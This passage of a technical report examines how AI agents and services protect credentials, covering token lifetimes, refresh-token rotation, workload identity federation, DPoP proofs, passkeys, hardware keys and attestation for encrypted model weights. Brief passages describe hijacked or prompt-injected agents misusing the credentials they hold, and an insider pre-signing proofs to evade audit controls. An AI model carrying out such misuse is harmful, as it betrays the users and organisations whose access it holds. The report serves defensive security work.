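code = Truncate(HMAC(K, T))

K is a secret key that the phone and the service share. T counts the X-second steps since a starting time T₀, where X is normally 30. HMAC combines K and T into a value that nobody can compute without K, and Truncate shortens it to a few digits. If T₀ is zero, T changes from 1 at 59 seconds to 2 at 60 seconds, and the code changes with it. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that services also accept the previous step's code to allow for network delay, so each code works for up to a minute.

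The service needs its own copy of K to check a code, so a thief who steals the service's keys can produce every future code. Lamport's scheme avoids this weakness. Neither scheme protects a user if a thief obtains x or K from the user's own device.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

A program may send thousands of requests an hour, and logging in for each one would be slow. With OAuth, the program instead sends an access token with every request and sends its refresh token only to the login server. Fewer systems receive the refresh token, so it has fewer chances to leak.

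Many access tokens are JSON web tokens (JWTs), signed strings that list the holder's permissions and usually an expiry time. Okta explains that a server can check a JWT without consulting a central database. This saves time, but the server may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, so the expiry time matters more. Most of the JWTs in the August 2026 dump lasted between a few minutes and an hour.

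Refresh tokens last longer, and rotation can reveal that someone has stolen one. Each refresh token works once, and the server sends a replacement with the new access token. Suppose a thief copies refresh token R1 from a laptop:

- If the laptop uses R1 first, it receives R2. The thief then sends R1, which the server recognises as already used.
- If the thief uses R1 first, the thief receives R2. The server detects the reuse when the laptop sends R1.

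In both cases the server can detect that two callers hold the same token but can't identify the thief. Auth0's *Refresh token rotation* says the server should then cancel the whole token family, meaning every refresh token descended from the original. The owner can log in again, but the thief has to steal a new token. WorkOS, which sells login software, says that apps that can't keep a secret of their own must either rotate their refresh tokens or tie them to a key.

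Detection depends on both the owner and the thief using the token. If the owner has stopped using the app, the thief can keep renewing access without triggering an alarm. Legitimate programs can also trigger false alarms. An anonymous developers' guide, *refresh_token_reused & reuse detection*, describes two processes that send the same refresh token at nearly the same time. The server treats the second request as theft and logs the user out everywhere. This could be a nuisance for AI agents, since several copies of an agent may share one login. Auth0's *Configure Refresh Token Rotation* describes a grace period of a few seconds in which reuse raises no alarm, but a thief who reuses the token in that period also escapes detection.

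### Workload identity federation

A cloud job that starts at three in the morning has nobody to log in for it. Workload identity federation lets the job, or workload, use an identity that its hosting platform already gives it. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* uses the example of a job on GitHub's servers that calls an OpenAI model. An administrator first tells OpenAI to trust identity statements signed by GitHub, and to accept only those for a particular repository and branch. The administrator also chooses the service account, a non-human account with its own permissions, that the job will use. The exchange then takes four steps:

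1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement naming its repository and branch.
2. The job sends this token to OpenAI.
3. OpenAI checks the signature with GitHub's public key and compares the details with the administrator's rule.
4. OpenAI returns an access token for the service account.

OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* limits the access token to one hour or the time left on the identity token, whichever is shorter. OpenAI issues no refresh token, so a job that needs more time repeats the exchange. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a similar exchange in which the customer can choose a lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, but the access token can last no more than twice the time left on the identity token. A job whose identity token has ten minutes left can get up to twenty minutes of access from Anthropic, but only ten from OpenAI.

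The *Tutorial* from SPIRL, which sells workload identities, adds that Anthropic can accept each identity token only once, which stops a thief from replaying one that the job has already exchanged. The access token that the job receives in return is still a bearer secret, which anyone holding a copy can use. Tying it to a key would make a stolen copy harder to use, but OpenAI's federation tokens are not tied to one.

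### How much time a thief has left

If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any moment while it is valid, the stolen copy will work for half the token's lifetime on average. For a one-hour token, that average is 30 minutes. For a key that its owner replaces every 90 days, it is 45 days, or 2,160 times as long.

If the thief waits for a time D before trying the token, it still works with probability

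P = 1 − D/T

as long as D is less than T, and never works after that.

Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports an experiment that measured D. Researchers at the security company Entro deliberately published working Amazon cloud keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Attackers took 17 minutes on average to first try a key, and 9 minutes in the fastest case. The table compares a 17-minute delay with longer ones.

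| Lifetime | Average time left | Works after 17 minutes | Works after 1 day | Works after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 days | 45 days | Over 99.9% | 99% | 67% |

A one-hour token lasts too long to stop an attacker this fast. To bring the attacker's chance of success below 10%, a service would need tokens that last less than about 19 minutes. But Entro's result comes from long-lived keys posted where automated scanners look for them, and developers have little reason to write a one-hour token into published code. Entro also sells protection for such keys, and its result covers only a few deliberate leaks.

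One-hour tokens protect much better against slower thieves. Some of the session tokens in Okta's free dump were still valid months after infostealers had collected them. A buyer of one-hour tokens would have to receive and use them almost immediately.

A short lifetime also limits the damage from a fast thief. A thief who starts after 17 minutes gets an average of about 15 minutes of use from a one-hour token, counting thefts where the token has already expired. The theft from the Mexican software firm cost about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, 15 minutes of use would cost roughly $440, while 45 days of undetected use would cost about $1.85 million. A thief who wants data instead of free model use may need only a minute.

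### The problem of the first secret

A program has to show that it is entitled to a temporary credential before a service issues one. If it does this with a long-lived secret, a thief can steal that secret instead. In 1981, Lamport acknowledged the related limit that a system cannot distinguish two people who present the same password.

xAI's temporary tokens for voice applications show the problem. Tech Dev Notes' *Ephemeral Tokens* (2026), a copy of xAI's documentation, explains that a developer's server requests each token with an ordinary API key and passes it to the user's browser or phone. The users never receive the API key, but anyone who steals it from the server can request new tokens. Google's *Ephemeral tokens* warns that its similar tokens are only as secure as the server's own login checks. If those checks are weak, a stranger can simply ask the server for a token.

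Refresh tokens are also worth stealing. Anthropic's *WIF reference* says that when a developer logs in interactively, Anthropic's software saves the refresh token in a local file. The file's permissions keep out other users of the computer, but not malware running under the developer's own account. Okta recommends keeping refresh tokens in the operating system's protected store or a password manager, although some of the infostealers Microsoft tracked also steal from the Mac's password store.

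Federation avoids storing a long-lived secret with the program. OpenAI's *Google Cloud* guide tells customers to attach a service account to their virtual machine and not to download any keys for it. The program requests a short-lived identity token from Google's metadata server, which supplies cloud machines with information about themselves. Google can confirm the machine's identity because it runs the machine.

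This moves the risk to the identity provider. Anthropic says federation is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider", because anyone who stole the provider's signing key could forge an identity token for any workload that relies on that provider. A more common danger is a careless rule. If an administrator accepts tokens from every repository in a company's GitHub account, someone who can run a job in a neglected test project can get the same access as the production system. Still, a large cloud company can guard a few signing keys far more closely than its customers can guard thousands of API keys in settings files.

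### A thief who stays on the machine

Shorter token lifetimes don't stop malware that remains on a machine, because it can copy each new token when it arrives or request tokens in the program's name. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point about short-lived workload certificates, which show that a trusted process is running but don't guarantee what it will do next. An agent that an attacker has taken over would therefore keep receiving new credentials.

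If METR's agent had used one-hour tokens, the attacker would have had to obtain about 500 of them to keep access for three weeks. A simple program could have sent the requests, but each request would have given METR another chance to notice. Closing the agent to the public would also have ended the attacker's access within an hour.

Expiry helps most after the thief has lost access to the machine. If the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack had lasted only an hour, they would have expired long before GitHub revoked them, without anyone having to find the victims.

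Developers can also keep temporary credentials out of the sandbox where an agent runs. With Anthropic's federated agent access, Claude uses a short-lived signed token to identify itself to a customer's systems. According to Anthropic's documentation, a separate proxy holds the credentials Claude gets in return, and the sandbox never receives them. An attacker who controls the sandbox can't copy them, but might still persuade the agent to use them. If the customer withdraws access, Claude stops using it within about a minute, but any credential already issued remains valid until it expires.

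### When rotation fails or never happens

Replacing secrets frequently creates more chances for failure. Some Anthropic customers enter their identity provider's public keys by hand. If the provider changes its signing key and the customer forgets to update the entry, every exchange fails. Even when Anthropic fetches the keys itself, exchanges can fail for up to a minute if the provider starts using a new key without publishing it in advance. Anthropic allows for clock errors of only 30 seconds, so it may reject a valid identity token from a machine with an inaccurate clock.

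Many owners never rotate their secrets because doing so might break something, which helps explain why most of the old credentials that GitGuardian retested still worked. Supporters of short-lived secrets reply that this risk is a reason to automate rotation. Anthropic's software kits first try to renew a token two minutes before it expires and report an error only if they still have no replacement with 30 seconds left, so a program can keep running if the login server fails briefly.

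But automation doesn't remove old keys. If a developer sets up federation but leaves an API key in the program's settings, Anthropic's kits use the key without warning. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses federation instead of the leftover key. With either product, a thief who has copied the old key can use it until the owner deletes it.

### What AI providers support in 2026

Anthropic made workload identity federation generally available on 17 June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). OpenAI's version was in use by 8 July, when Aembit announced a product that connects to it (*OpenAI WIF credential provider now available*, 2026). OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* describes the same method for its service, which sells access to models from many companies. AWS lets customers create temporary keys for Claude from their existing AWS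 credentials.

| Provider | Temporary credential | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Federation token, one hour by default | All Claude API functions |
| OpenAI | Federation token, at most one hour | Most API functions, but not administration; Codex in beta |
| AWS | Short-term API key, 12 hours by default | Claude Platform on AWS |
| Google | Ephemeral token, with one minute to start a session and 30 minutes to use it by default | Gemini's Live API |
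| xAI | Ephemeral token | Voice Agent API |
| OpenRouter | Federation token | Business and Enterprise plans |

These options are voluntary, and Anthropic still accepts API keys so that customers can move one program at a time. NHI Mgmt Group's *Anthropic workload identity federation exposes the limits of app-by-app IAM* objects that federation with one provider secures access only to that provider. The analysis draws on a blog post by Aembit, which sells a product that manages such access across providers, but the objection fits what Skverer found among MCP servers. An agent may reach Claude with a one-hour token and then open a customer database with a password that nobody has changed for years.

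## The case for fresh proof that the caller holds a key

Anyone who copies a one-hour token can use it until it expires. Developers who favour proof of possession want a copied token to be useless from the start, so they require the caller to also answer a fresh challenge using a key it never sends. The idea is older than the web, and passkeys and some OAuth tokens now rely on it.

### The protocol and what each part prevents

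Engineers call this exchange challenge-response. A careful version has four steps:

1. The service picks an unpredictable nonce, n, and sends it to the caller.
2. The caller joins n, the service's name and the request into one message, signs it, and returns the signature with the request.
3. The service checks the signature with the public key, using the nonce it sent, its own name and the request it received.
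4. The service checks that nobody has used n before, then records it as used.

In symbols, with ‖ meaning "joined to":

signature = Sign(private key, n ‖ service name ‖ request)

Leaving out any part lets in a particular attack:

- **No nonce.** An attacker can replay a recorded request. A predictable nonce is little better, because an attacker who can get the caller to sign something today can collect answers to tomorrow's challenges.
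- **No service name.** Suppose an agent uses the same key for a payroll service and a dishonest tool server. The tool server asks the payroll service for a nonce and passes it to the agent as its own challenge, and the agent's signature then opens the payroll account. If the agent signs the name of the server it is connected to, the payroll service sees the wrong name and refuses.
- **No request.** An attacker who intercepts the message can attach the signature to a different request, such as one that deletes a file instead of reading it.
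- **No check for reuse.** An attacker can repeat the same request, which matters a great deal if the request is a payment.

### Nonces, timestamps and counters

With a nonce, the caller has to wait for an extra message from the service. Signing the current time instead avoids the wait. The service then accepts only messages signed within, say, the last minute, which requires reasonably accurate clocks. An attacker can replay a message until the minute is up unless the service keeps a record of the messages it has accepted.

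The caller can also sign a counter that goes up with every message, and the service can refuse any value no higher than the last one. This needs neither a clock nor an extra message, but the service has to store the latest value for every key, and requests that arrive out of order fail.

When a protocol relies on timestamps or counters, an attacker who controls the caller for a few minutes can sign messages with future times or high counter values and use them later. An unpredictable nonce prevents this because the attacker can't know in advance what to sign.

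Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder used nonces in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978). One of their protocols lets two computers, A and B, agree on a temporary session key with the help of a key server that already shares a secret key with each of them:

1. A sends the key server both computers' names and a nonce.
2. The key server replies with A's nonce, a new session key and a ticket, all encrypted with A's secret key. The ticket contains the session key and A's name, encrypted with B's secret key.
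3. A forwards the ticket to B.
4. B encrypts a nonce of its own with the session key and sends it to A.
5. A decrypts the nonce, subtracts one, encrypts the result with the session key and returns it.

A can tell that the session key is new because the reply contains A's nonce, but B has no such evidence. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Maria Sacco pointed out the consequence in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (1981). A thief who records a ticket and obtains its session key months later can send B the old ticket, and B will accept it because nothing in the ticket shows its age. B's challenge doesn't help, since anyone with the old session key can answer it.

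Denning and Sacco proposed adding a timestamp to the ticket. Needham and Schroeder later published a different fix, in which B supplies a nonce at the beginning and the key server puts it in the ticket. Kerberos, a login system used in many company networks, adopted timestamps and by default allows clocks to differ by up to five minutes.

### DPoP field by field

*RFC 9449* defines DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an IETF standard that adds these checks to OAuth. The program creates a key pair and signs a short message, called a proof, when it asks the login server for an access token. The server ties the token to a SHA-256 hash of the program's public key, a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with a different key. After that, the program sends a new proof with every request.

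Fett and colleagues give the example of a program reading a page at 17:50:18 UTC on 4 July 2019. Its proof contains these fields, apart from the optional nonce:

| Field | Value in the example | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Public key (jwk) | An elliptic-curve key | Its fingerprint matches the one tied to the token |
| Method (htm) | GET, meaning "read" | It matches the request |
| Address (htu) | A page called "protectedresource" | It matches the request, ignoring any search terms added to the address |
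| Time (iat) | 1562262618, in seconds since the start of 1970 | It is recent, preferably within seconds or minutes |
| Unique identifier (jti) | e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB | Nobody has already used it at this address |
| Token hash (ath) | A hash beginning fUHyO2r2 | It matches the token sent with the request |
| Server nonce (nonce) | Absent | If the server issued one, the proof contains it |

The signature alone does not show that the caller holds the key tied to the token, because anyone can create a key pair and sign a proof with it. The service therefore hashes the public key in the proof and compares the result with the token's key fingerprint. In the example, that fingerprint begins 0ZcOCORZ. The service can read the fingerprint from the token or request it from the login server. The example token expires at 18:50:16, just under an hour after the request.

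The unique identifier can be 96 random bits. Among a billion proofs, the chance that any two share an identifier is about 6 in a trillion. A service only needs to store each identifier for as long as it would accept the proof, so one that receives 1,000 requests a second and accepts each proof for one minute would store about 60,000. But DPoP doesn't require services to track identifiers, partly because several servers behind one address may not share memory.

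The token hash matters when a program uses one key for several tokens. Without the hash, an attacker could take a proof made for one user's token and present it with another user's token.

A server that requires a nonce rejects the program's first request and includes a nonce in the error message. The program then retries with a newly signed proof that contains the nonce. The server can send later nonces with its ordinary replies, which avoids more failed requests. A program may use a DPoP nonce several times, despite the name, because the nonce only limits the proof's age. The proof's unique identifier is what prevents anyone from using the same proof twice.

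### What a thief can do with the token, the proof or the key

A thief who finds an access token in a server's log can't use it at a service that checks DPoP. The thief doesn't have the owner's key, and a proof signed with the thief's own key has the wrong fingerprint. But a service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Fett and colleagues require services that support both kinds of token to reject a DPoP token presented without a proof.

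A thief who captures both the token and a proof can send another request to the same address with the same method until the proof expires. If the service rejects proofs whose identifiers it has already seen, the thief's request has to arrive before the owner's, which the thief could arrange by taking over a gateway and holding the owner's request back. If several servers don't share their lists of identifiers, the thief might succeed once at each server.

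A thief can keep making requests without the key by preparing proofs dated in the future. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who creates such proofs on a work computer and copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. Sixty proofs would be enough for one request a minute for an hour. Each proof contains a hash of the access token, so the proofs become useless when that token expires, and the employee can't prepare proofs for a replacement token before it is issued. Servers can prevent the attack by requiring each proof to include a recent nonce that they supplied. For services that don't use nonces, Fett and colleagues recommend short-lived access tokens.

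A thief who copies the private key and a current access token can make valid proofs and use the token from any computer until it expires. With the key and a refresh token, the thief can usually keep renewing access until someone revokes it. The key alone gives no access, because DPoP restricts who can use a token and doesn't control who can get one. But a program that keeps its key in a file may well keep its tokens in the same folder.

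### What DPoP leaves unsigned

A DPoP proof doesn't cover a request's body, most of its headers (lines of information sent ahead of the body) or the query parameters in its URL. Requests to language models typically put the prompt in the body, so a thief with a captured proof and token could replace the prompt with their own if the service hasn't already accepted the proof. Fett and colleagues limited what the proof signs to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, to protect the rest.

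Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, add a hash of the request body to a DPoP-style proof. Their prototype is for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant needs a new proof for every request to fetch the current model or submit an update. Two programs can write the same data with different spacing, which would change the hash, so the prototype converts the body to a standard form before hashing it. They tested the prototype with a small collection of handwritten digits and included requests with mismatched keys, but they don't show how the system would cope with a large commercial model.

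Developers who want to cover the whole request can choose between two other standards. One of them, *RFC 8705* by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, ties an access token to the program's certificate, a file containing its public key. While setting up the TLS connection, the program proves that it holds the private key by signing data that includes fresh random values from both sides. This single proof covers everything the program sends over that connection. The service then compares the certificate's fingerprint with the one tied to the token.

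Tying access tokens to the caller's TLS certificate works well between two company servers but badly in a browser, which may interrupt the user with a list of certificates. Replacing the certificate also invalidates every token tied to it. Many companies end the TLS connection at a proxy in front of the service, and the proxy must then pass the certificate details to the service securely. Campbell and colleagues leave each company to decide how the proxy does this.

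*RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) lets a program sign whichever parts of a request the developer selects. To cover the body, the program puts a hash of it in a header and signs the header. The service must check both the signature and the hash; otherwise an attacker could replace the body and leave the signed header unchanged. The signature stays with the request when it passes through a proxy, but the signature check fails if the proxy changes a signed part.

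| | DPoP | Certificate-bound token | Signed HTTP request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Method, address and token | The whole connection | Parts the developer selects |
| When the program makes it | Every request | Every connection | Every request |
| What makes it fresh | Time, identifier and optional server nonce | Random values exchanged during setup | Optional times and nonce |
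| Main difficulty | The body is unsigned | Proxies that end the connection | Proxies that alter signed parts |

Signed requests leave the most room for mistakes. Backman and colleagues note that a service which ignores the result of the signature check will still answer every legitimate request correctly. Its developers won't notice the fault unless they also test with invalid signatures.

### Passkeys and imitation websites

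A passkey uses challenge-response to log a person in. When the user registers, their device creates a key pair for that website alone and gives the site the public key. At each login, the site sends a challenge, the user approves with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge and data that identifies the site.

The browser, not the user, supplies the site's identity. Ganesan credits this design with making passkeys resistant to phishing. A fake bank login page can trick a customer into giving away a six-digit code. With a passkey, the browser looks for a key that belongs to the fake site's address and finds none. If the attacker persuades the customer to create a new passkey there, the bank won't recognise it.

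An AI agent can't use passkeys on its own because each login needs a person's approval. Ganesan proposes an equivalent in which the software that runs the agent reads the service's identity from the live connection. The model can request an action, but it can't choose which service's name goes into the signature. If hidden instructions on a web page send the agent to an attacker's server, the agent has no key for that server. The instructions could still make the agent misuse a service it has permission to use. Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation.

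### Detecting a cloned key with a counter

Passkey signatures also include a counter, which can reveal that someone has copied the key. Suppose a device's counter stands at 41 when a thief copies both the key and the counter:

- If the thief logs in first, the copy sends 42 and the service accepts it. When the owner next logs in, the original device also sends 42, which is no higher than the stored value.
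- If the owner logs in first, the service stores 42. The thief's copy then sends 42 and fails the check.

As with a reused refresh token, a failed check means there are probably two copies, but it doesn't show which one is genuine. The thief can set the copied counter to 1,000 so that the thief's logins pass and the check fails only when the owner next logs in.

Under the passkey standard, a counter that fails to rise is a warning, and the service decides how to respond. Many passkeys sync between a person's phone and laptop by design. Their counters usually stay at zero, so they can't reveal another copy.

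Ganesan's design for agents is stricter and revokes the key at once. This could cause false alarms, because an agent may send several requests at the same time. If request 58 arrives before request 57, the service will detect a falling counter and revoke a key that nobody has copied. A service could avoid this by accepting each value in a small recent range once, but it would have to keep more records.

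### A copied private key passes every check

All these methods test whether the caller can use the right private key, so a caller who copied that key from an ordinary file also passes.

Thieves already steal keys used to sign requests. A program that uses an Amazon cloud key normally signs each request with the secret part of the key and doesn't send that part. Entro deliberately leaked keys of this type, and signing didn't protect them because the leaked text included the signing secret.

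Backman and colleagues advise signers to replace their keys regularly. Keeping the key in hardware that won't release it prevents it from being copied. Without either measure, proof of possession still protects against leaks from logs, proxies and dishonest services, but it adds much less protection against an infostealer.

### Adoption in late 2026

DPoP suits MCP because an agent's request may pass through many parties, and any server that receives a bearer token could use it elsewhere. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the authorization relationships may span several systems and organisations.

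According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, MCP has required audience-bound tokens since mid-2025. Each token names the server that should accept it, so a dishonest server can't use it at another server. A thief can still use a stolen token at the server it names, but DPoP would prevent that too.

DPoP doesn't appear to be a standard part of MCP. Descope, which sells login software, lists six authorization changes in the July 2026 revision and three official extensions: Enterprise-Managed Authorization, MCP Apps and Tasks. One of the listed changes ties a program's registration to the login server that issued it, but doesn't tie each token to a key. Ganesan refers to a DPoP extension for MCP, but says MCP authorization issues bearer tokens by default.

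Most MCP servers couldn't use DPoP without larger changes, because it extends OAuth, which few of the servers in Skverer's survey used. A server that needs a static API key for an outside service can't add DPoP unless that service supports it.

AI providers' APIs still rely mainly on bearer secrets, including the API keys and federation tokens that OpenAI and Anthropic issue. Amazon is an exception because its Bedrock service accepts signed requests for model calls, although it also offers bearer API keys.

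A provider could start by having its login server tie only the refresh token to a key and keep issuing ordinary access tokens, which Fett and colleagues allow. The services that receive access tokens would then need no new software. A copied access token would still work, but a thief who copied only the refresh token couldn't use it to get new access tokens.

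## The case for keys that cannot leave the hardware

A private key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as an API key. With a hardware key, a chip creates the private key and does all the signing, so the key never appears in files or memory that other software can read. A thief who copies those files and memory still can't make another machine pass as the original.

These developers doubt that software alone can protect a key, because malware running under a user's account can read whatever the user's browser can read. In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which encrypts sensitive browser data, but Okta reports that infostealer developers quickly found ways around it. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) conclude in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone can't reliably stop malware from stealing cookies, the small files in which browsers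 keep session tokens. They are promoting Google's hardware-based alternative, but Google's experience with App-Bound Encryption supports their conclusion.

### What the hardware protects

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or an equivalent part of the main processor, found in most recent Windows computers. It creates key pairs, keeps the private keys and signs data on request. Apple's Secure Enclave does the same in Macs and iPhones. Both protect keys but not the programs that use them, which still keep their session tokens and data in ordinary memory.

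A server TEE protects a running program and its data as well as its keys. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's operator can't read. NVIDIA's H100 and later chips extend this protection to the GPU, the processor that does most of a model's calculations. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) states that an operator who takes a snapshot of the virtual machine's memory gets only encrypted data.

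Hardware adds little against a level 1 attacker, because a captured answer to a fresh challenge is already useless. Against the other three levels, it limits the attacker to the following:

| Attacker | TPM or Secure Enclave | Server TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: reads files or memory once | Tokens and data, but not the key | Encrypted memory |
| Level 3: runs code on the machine | Use of the key | Outside the TEE, encrypted memory; inside it, everything the program can read |
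| Level 4: controls firmware or hardware | Use of the key, and perhaps a copy | With firmware, encrypted memory; with physical access, perhaps keys and data |

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a distant service check that a program is running in a genuine TEE, but only if the machine's operator can't copy the attestation key. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, note that this implies some help from hardware. With TDX, the check works as follows:

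1. The verifier, which may be the service itself or a company it trusts, sends the virtual machine a nonce.
2. The processor produces a report containing the nonce and a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded when it started.
3. A separate protected program on the server signs the report with the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates. A key specific to that processor vouches for the attestation key, and Intel vouches for the processor's key.
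5. The verifier appraises the report. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the measurement is on a list of approved software, and that the firmware is recent enough.

The GPU needs its own check. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how software in the virtual machine sends an NVIDIA GPU a nonce and receives a signed report. The GPU creates its attestation key when it starts, and a permanent key inside the chip certifies the attestation key. The verifier checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the report with measurements that NVIDIA publishes.

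Schambach and colleagues attested a server's CPU and GPU together 100 times, taking 1.16 seconds on average. Attestation would probably take longer in practice. Their verifier ran on the same server, which removed network delays, and it skipped some checks because the hardware was a pre-production model.

The nonce prevents a simple replay. Suppose an operator runs approved software on Monday and saves the signed report. On Tuesday the operator installs altered software that copies any secret it receives. If the verifier doesn't use nonces, the operator can send Monday's report and pass, because the signature and certificates are genuine and the measurement is on the approved list. With a nonce, the verifier would reject the report because it doesn't contain Tuesday's value.

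A nonce doesn't prevent a relay, in which an altered machine forwards the service's challenge to a genuine machine and returns the genuine machine's report. To prevent this, the genuine machine creates a key pair in its protected memory and includes the public key in its report. The service encrypts the secret with that key, so the altered machine can't read it. This also makes an old report less useful, but the nonce still matters in case an attacker has since extracted the old private key.

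Passing the check shows only that the machine started with approved software. That software may have bugs, and many cloud systems download the main application after the processor has taken its measurement. Asad and colleagues deal with the later download by including a list of approved applications, or the customer's public key, in the measured software. The machine then runs only applications that are on the list or signed by the customer.

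### Browser sessions tied to a device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a web standard that Google designed with Microsoft, use hardware keys to protect the session tokens that infostealers take from browsers. After the user logs in, the website asks the browser to register a key. The browser has the TPM or Secure Enclave create a key pair for that session and sends the public key to the site. The site then issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. To renew it, the browser must return a challenge signed with the private key.

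The short-lived cookie is still a bearer secret. Report URI, a web-security service that uses DBSC, issues cookies that last five minutes. A thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for two and a half minutes on average and can't renew it from another computer.

Signing every request, as DPoP does, would make a stolen cookie useless immediately, but security hardware is slow. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* warns that all programs on a computer share the TPM and that frequent renewals may exceed its limits. When the TPM is busy, Chrome falls back on a long-lived cookie if the site has issued one. A site that accepts that cookie by itself would also accept it from a thief.

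DBSC also works without attestation. Ackerman and colleagues say the site receives only a public key for each session, which protects users' privacy because sites can't use the key to track a device. But this means a site can't verify that the private key is in hardware. On computers without suitable hardware, Chrome doesn't register a key, and Report URI logs the user in with an ordinary session.

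Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, checked browser support on 3 October 2026:

| Browser | Support for DBSC |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Windows since version 146, after a gradual release in 145; reaching Macs from version 147; not on Linux or phones |
| Edge | Since version 147, probably on both Windows and Mac |
| Safari | Under discussion |
| Firefox | None announced; Mozilla has taken a negative position |

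Edge's support is less certain than Chrome's. Microsoft's release note doesn't list operating systems, so Delitz inferred them from the code Edge shares with Chrome. According to Report URI's documentation, only Chrome has released DBSC.

Each website also has to add DBSC to its own servers, and Okta says adoption is in its "early days". The largest known deployment is Google's own. In May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that the protection was on by default for Workspace customers who use Chrome on Windows.

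Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft where Google has used DBSC, but they give no figures. Okta's August dump doesn't test the claim, because Okta didn't try to replay the Google tokens in it.

### Hardware keys for AI agents

DBSC protects browser sessions, so it doesn't help an agent that calls services directly. Ganesan proposes an Agent Authenticator, a separate program that keeps an agent's keys in hardware and signs requests on the agent's behalf. Neither the model nor any program it starts receives a private key. The proposal is a single-author preprint dated November 2026. It has not been fully implemented, so nobody has measured how secure or fast it would be.

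In Ganesan's design, each agent has a different key for each service, so ten agents that all use GitHub and npm would have twenty keys. An agent that moves from a laptop to a cloud server gets a new key there, which lasts for one task. A person has to approve what each key may do.

When an agent registers with a service, the service sends a nonce, and the authenticator returns a public key with an attestation of how the hardware protects the private key. Manufacturers use different attestation formats, which few services could be expected to understand. The design therefore reduces them to four assurance levels:

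| Assurance level | Where the private key is |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or replaced by a cloud workload identity |
| AL2 | In dedicated hardware, such as a TPM or Secure Enclave |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also protects the agent's code |

A package registry could require AL2 or higher before it lets an agent publish software.

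Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked the credential theft in the Nx attack because the malware would have found no credentials on disk. This applies only to services that accept the new keys. For older services, the authenticator would obtain ordinary tokens, hide them from the model and rate the resulting actions no higher than AL1. Few of the MCP servers in Skverer's survey supported even OAuth, so many agents would probably rely on these ordinary tokens for years.

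### Weights that only approved machines can decrypt

A TPM can't hold terabytes of weights, and the GPU has to read the weights to run the model. A developer can instead encrypt the weights and give the much smaller decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. C8s, a system for running protected programs on rented servers, does this in five steps:

1. The developer stores the encrypted weights on ordinary servers and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
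2. A machine that needs the weights starts in a TEE, creates a temporary key pair and sends an attestation report that includes the public key.
3. C8s checks the machine's hardware and software, and checks that the developer's rules allow this software to use these weights.
4. The developer's key service checks the attestation again. It encrypts the decryption key with the machine's public key and sends back the result.
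5. The machine recovers the decryption key and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

An intruder who steals an engineer's access token might still download the files, but couldn't read them without the decryption key. The company that rents out the server can't read them either, if the TEE works as intended. This doesn't protect unencrypted copies elsewhere, such as any left on the machines that trained the model.

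The list of approved software becomes almost as sensitive as the decryption key. An attacker who could add a program to the list might get the weights without breaking any hardware. In C8s, the developer's key service can still refuse a request, so the developer has a second chance to stop the theft. If the key service can't encrypt a key for one particular machine, C8s briefly handles the unencrypted key itself, and an attacker who controlled that part of C8s could copy it.

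Manifold Labs uses a similar method to rent out computers with anonymous owners. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) explains that each virtual machine has an encrypted disk with its own key. The key service releases the key only after attestation, and each machine has to attest again about every 72 minutes with a new nonce. The CPU's signed report contains the GPU's, so an operator can't easily combine reports from two machines.

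Manifold also ties each virtual machine to the internet address it first used, to make it harder for the operator to run a copy elsewhere. But an address is a static identifier, and two servers behind one router can share it. The check also inconveniences honest operators, who have to request a new virtual machine if their address changes.

The two systems require different levels of trust in the people who have the hardware. Asad and colleagues trust the data centre not to tamper with its chips, because researchers showed in 2024 and 2025 that attackers with physical access can defeat current TEEs. Patidar and colleagues, some of whom work for Intel, assume that TDX still works when the operator has full physical control. This is much less cautious, especially when the operators are anonymous.

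### The slowdown on NVIDIA Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this protection slows a model down in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. In each comparison, they ran the same model from the same disks with the CPU and GPU protection on and then off.

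| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with patched software | About 1% or less in most tests |
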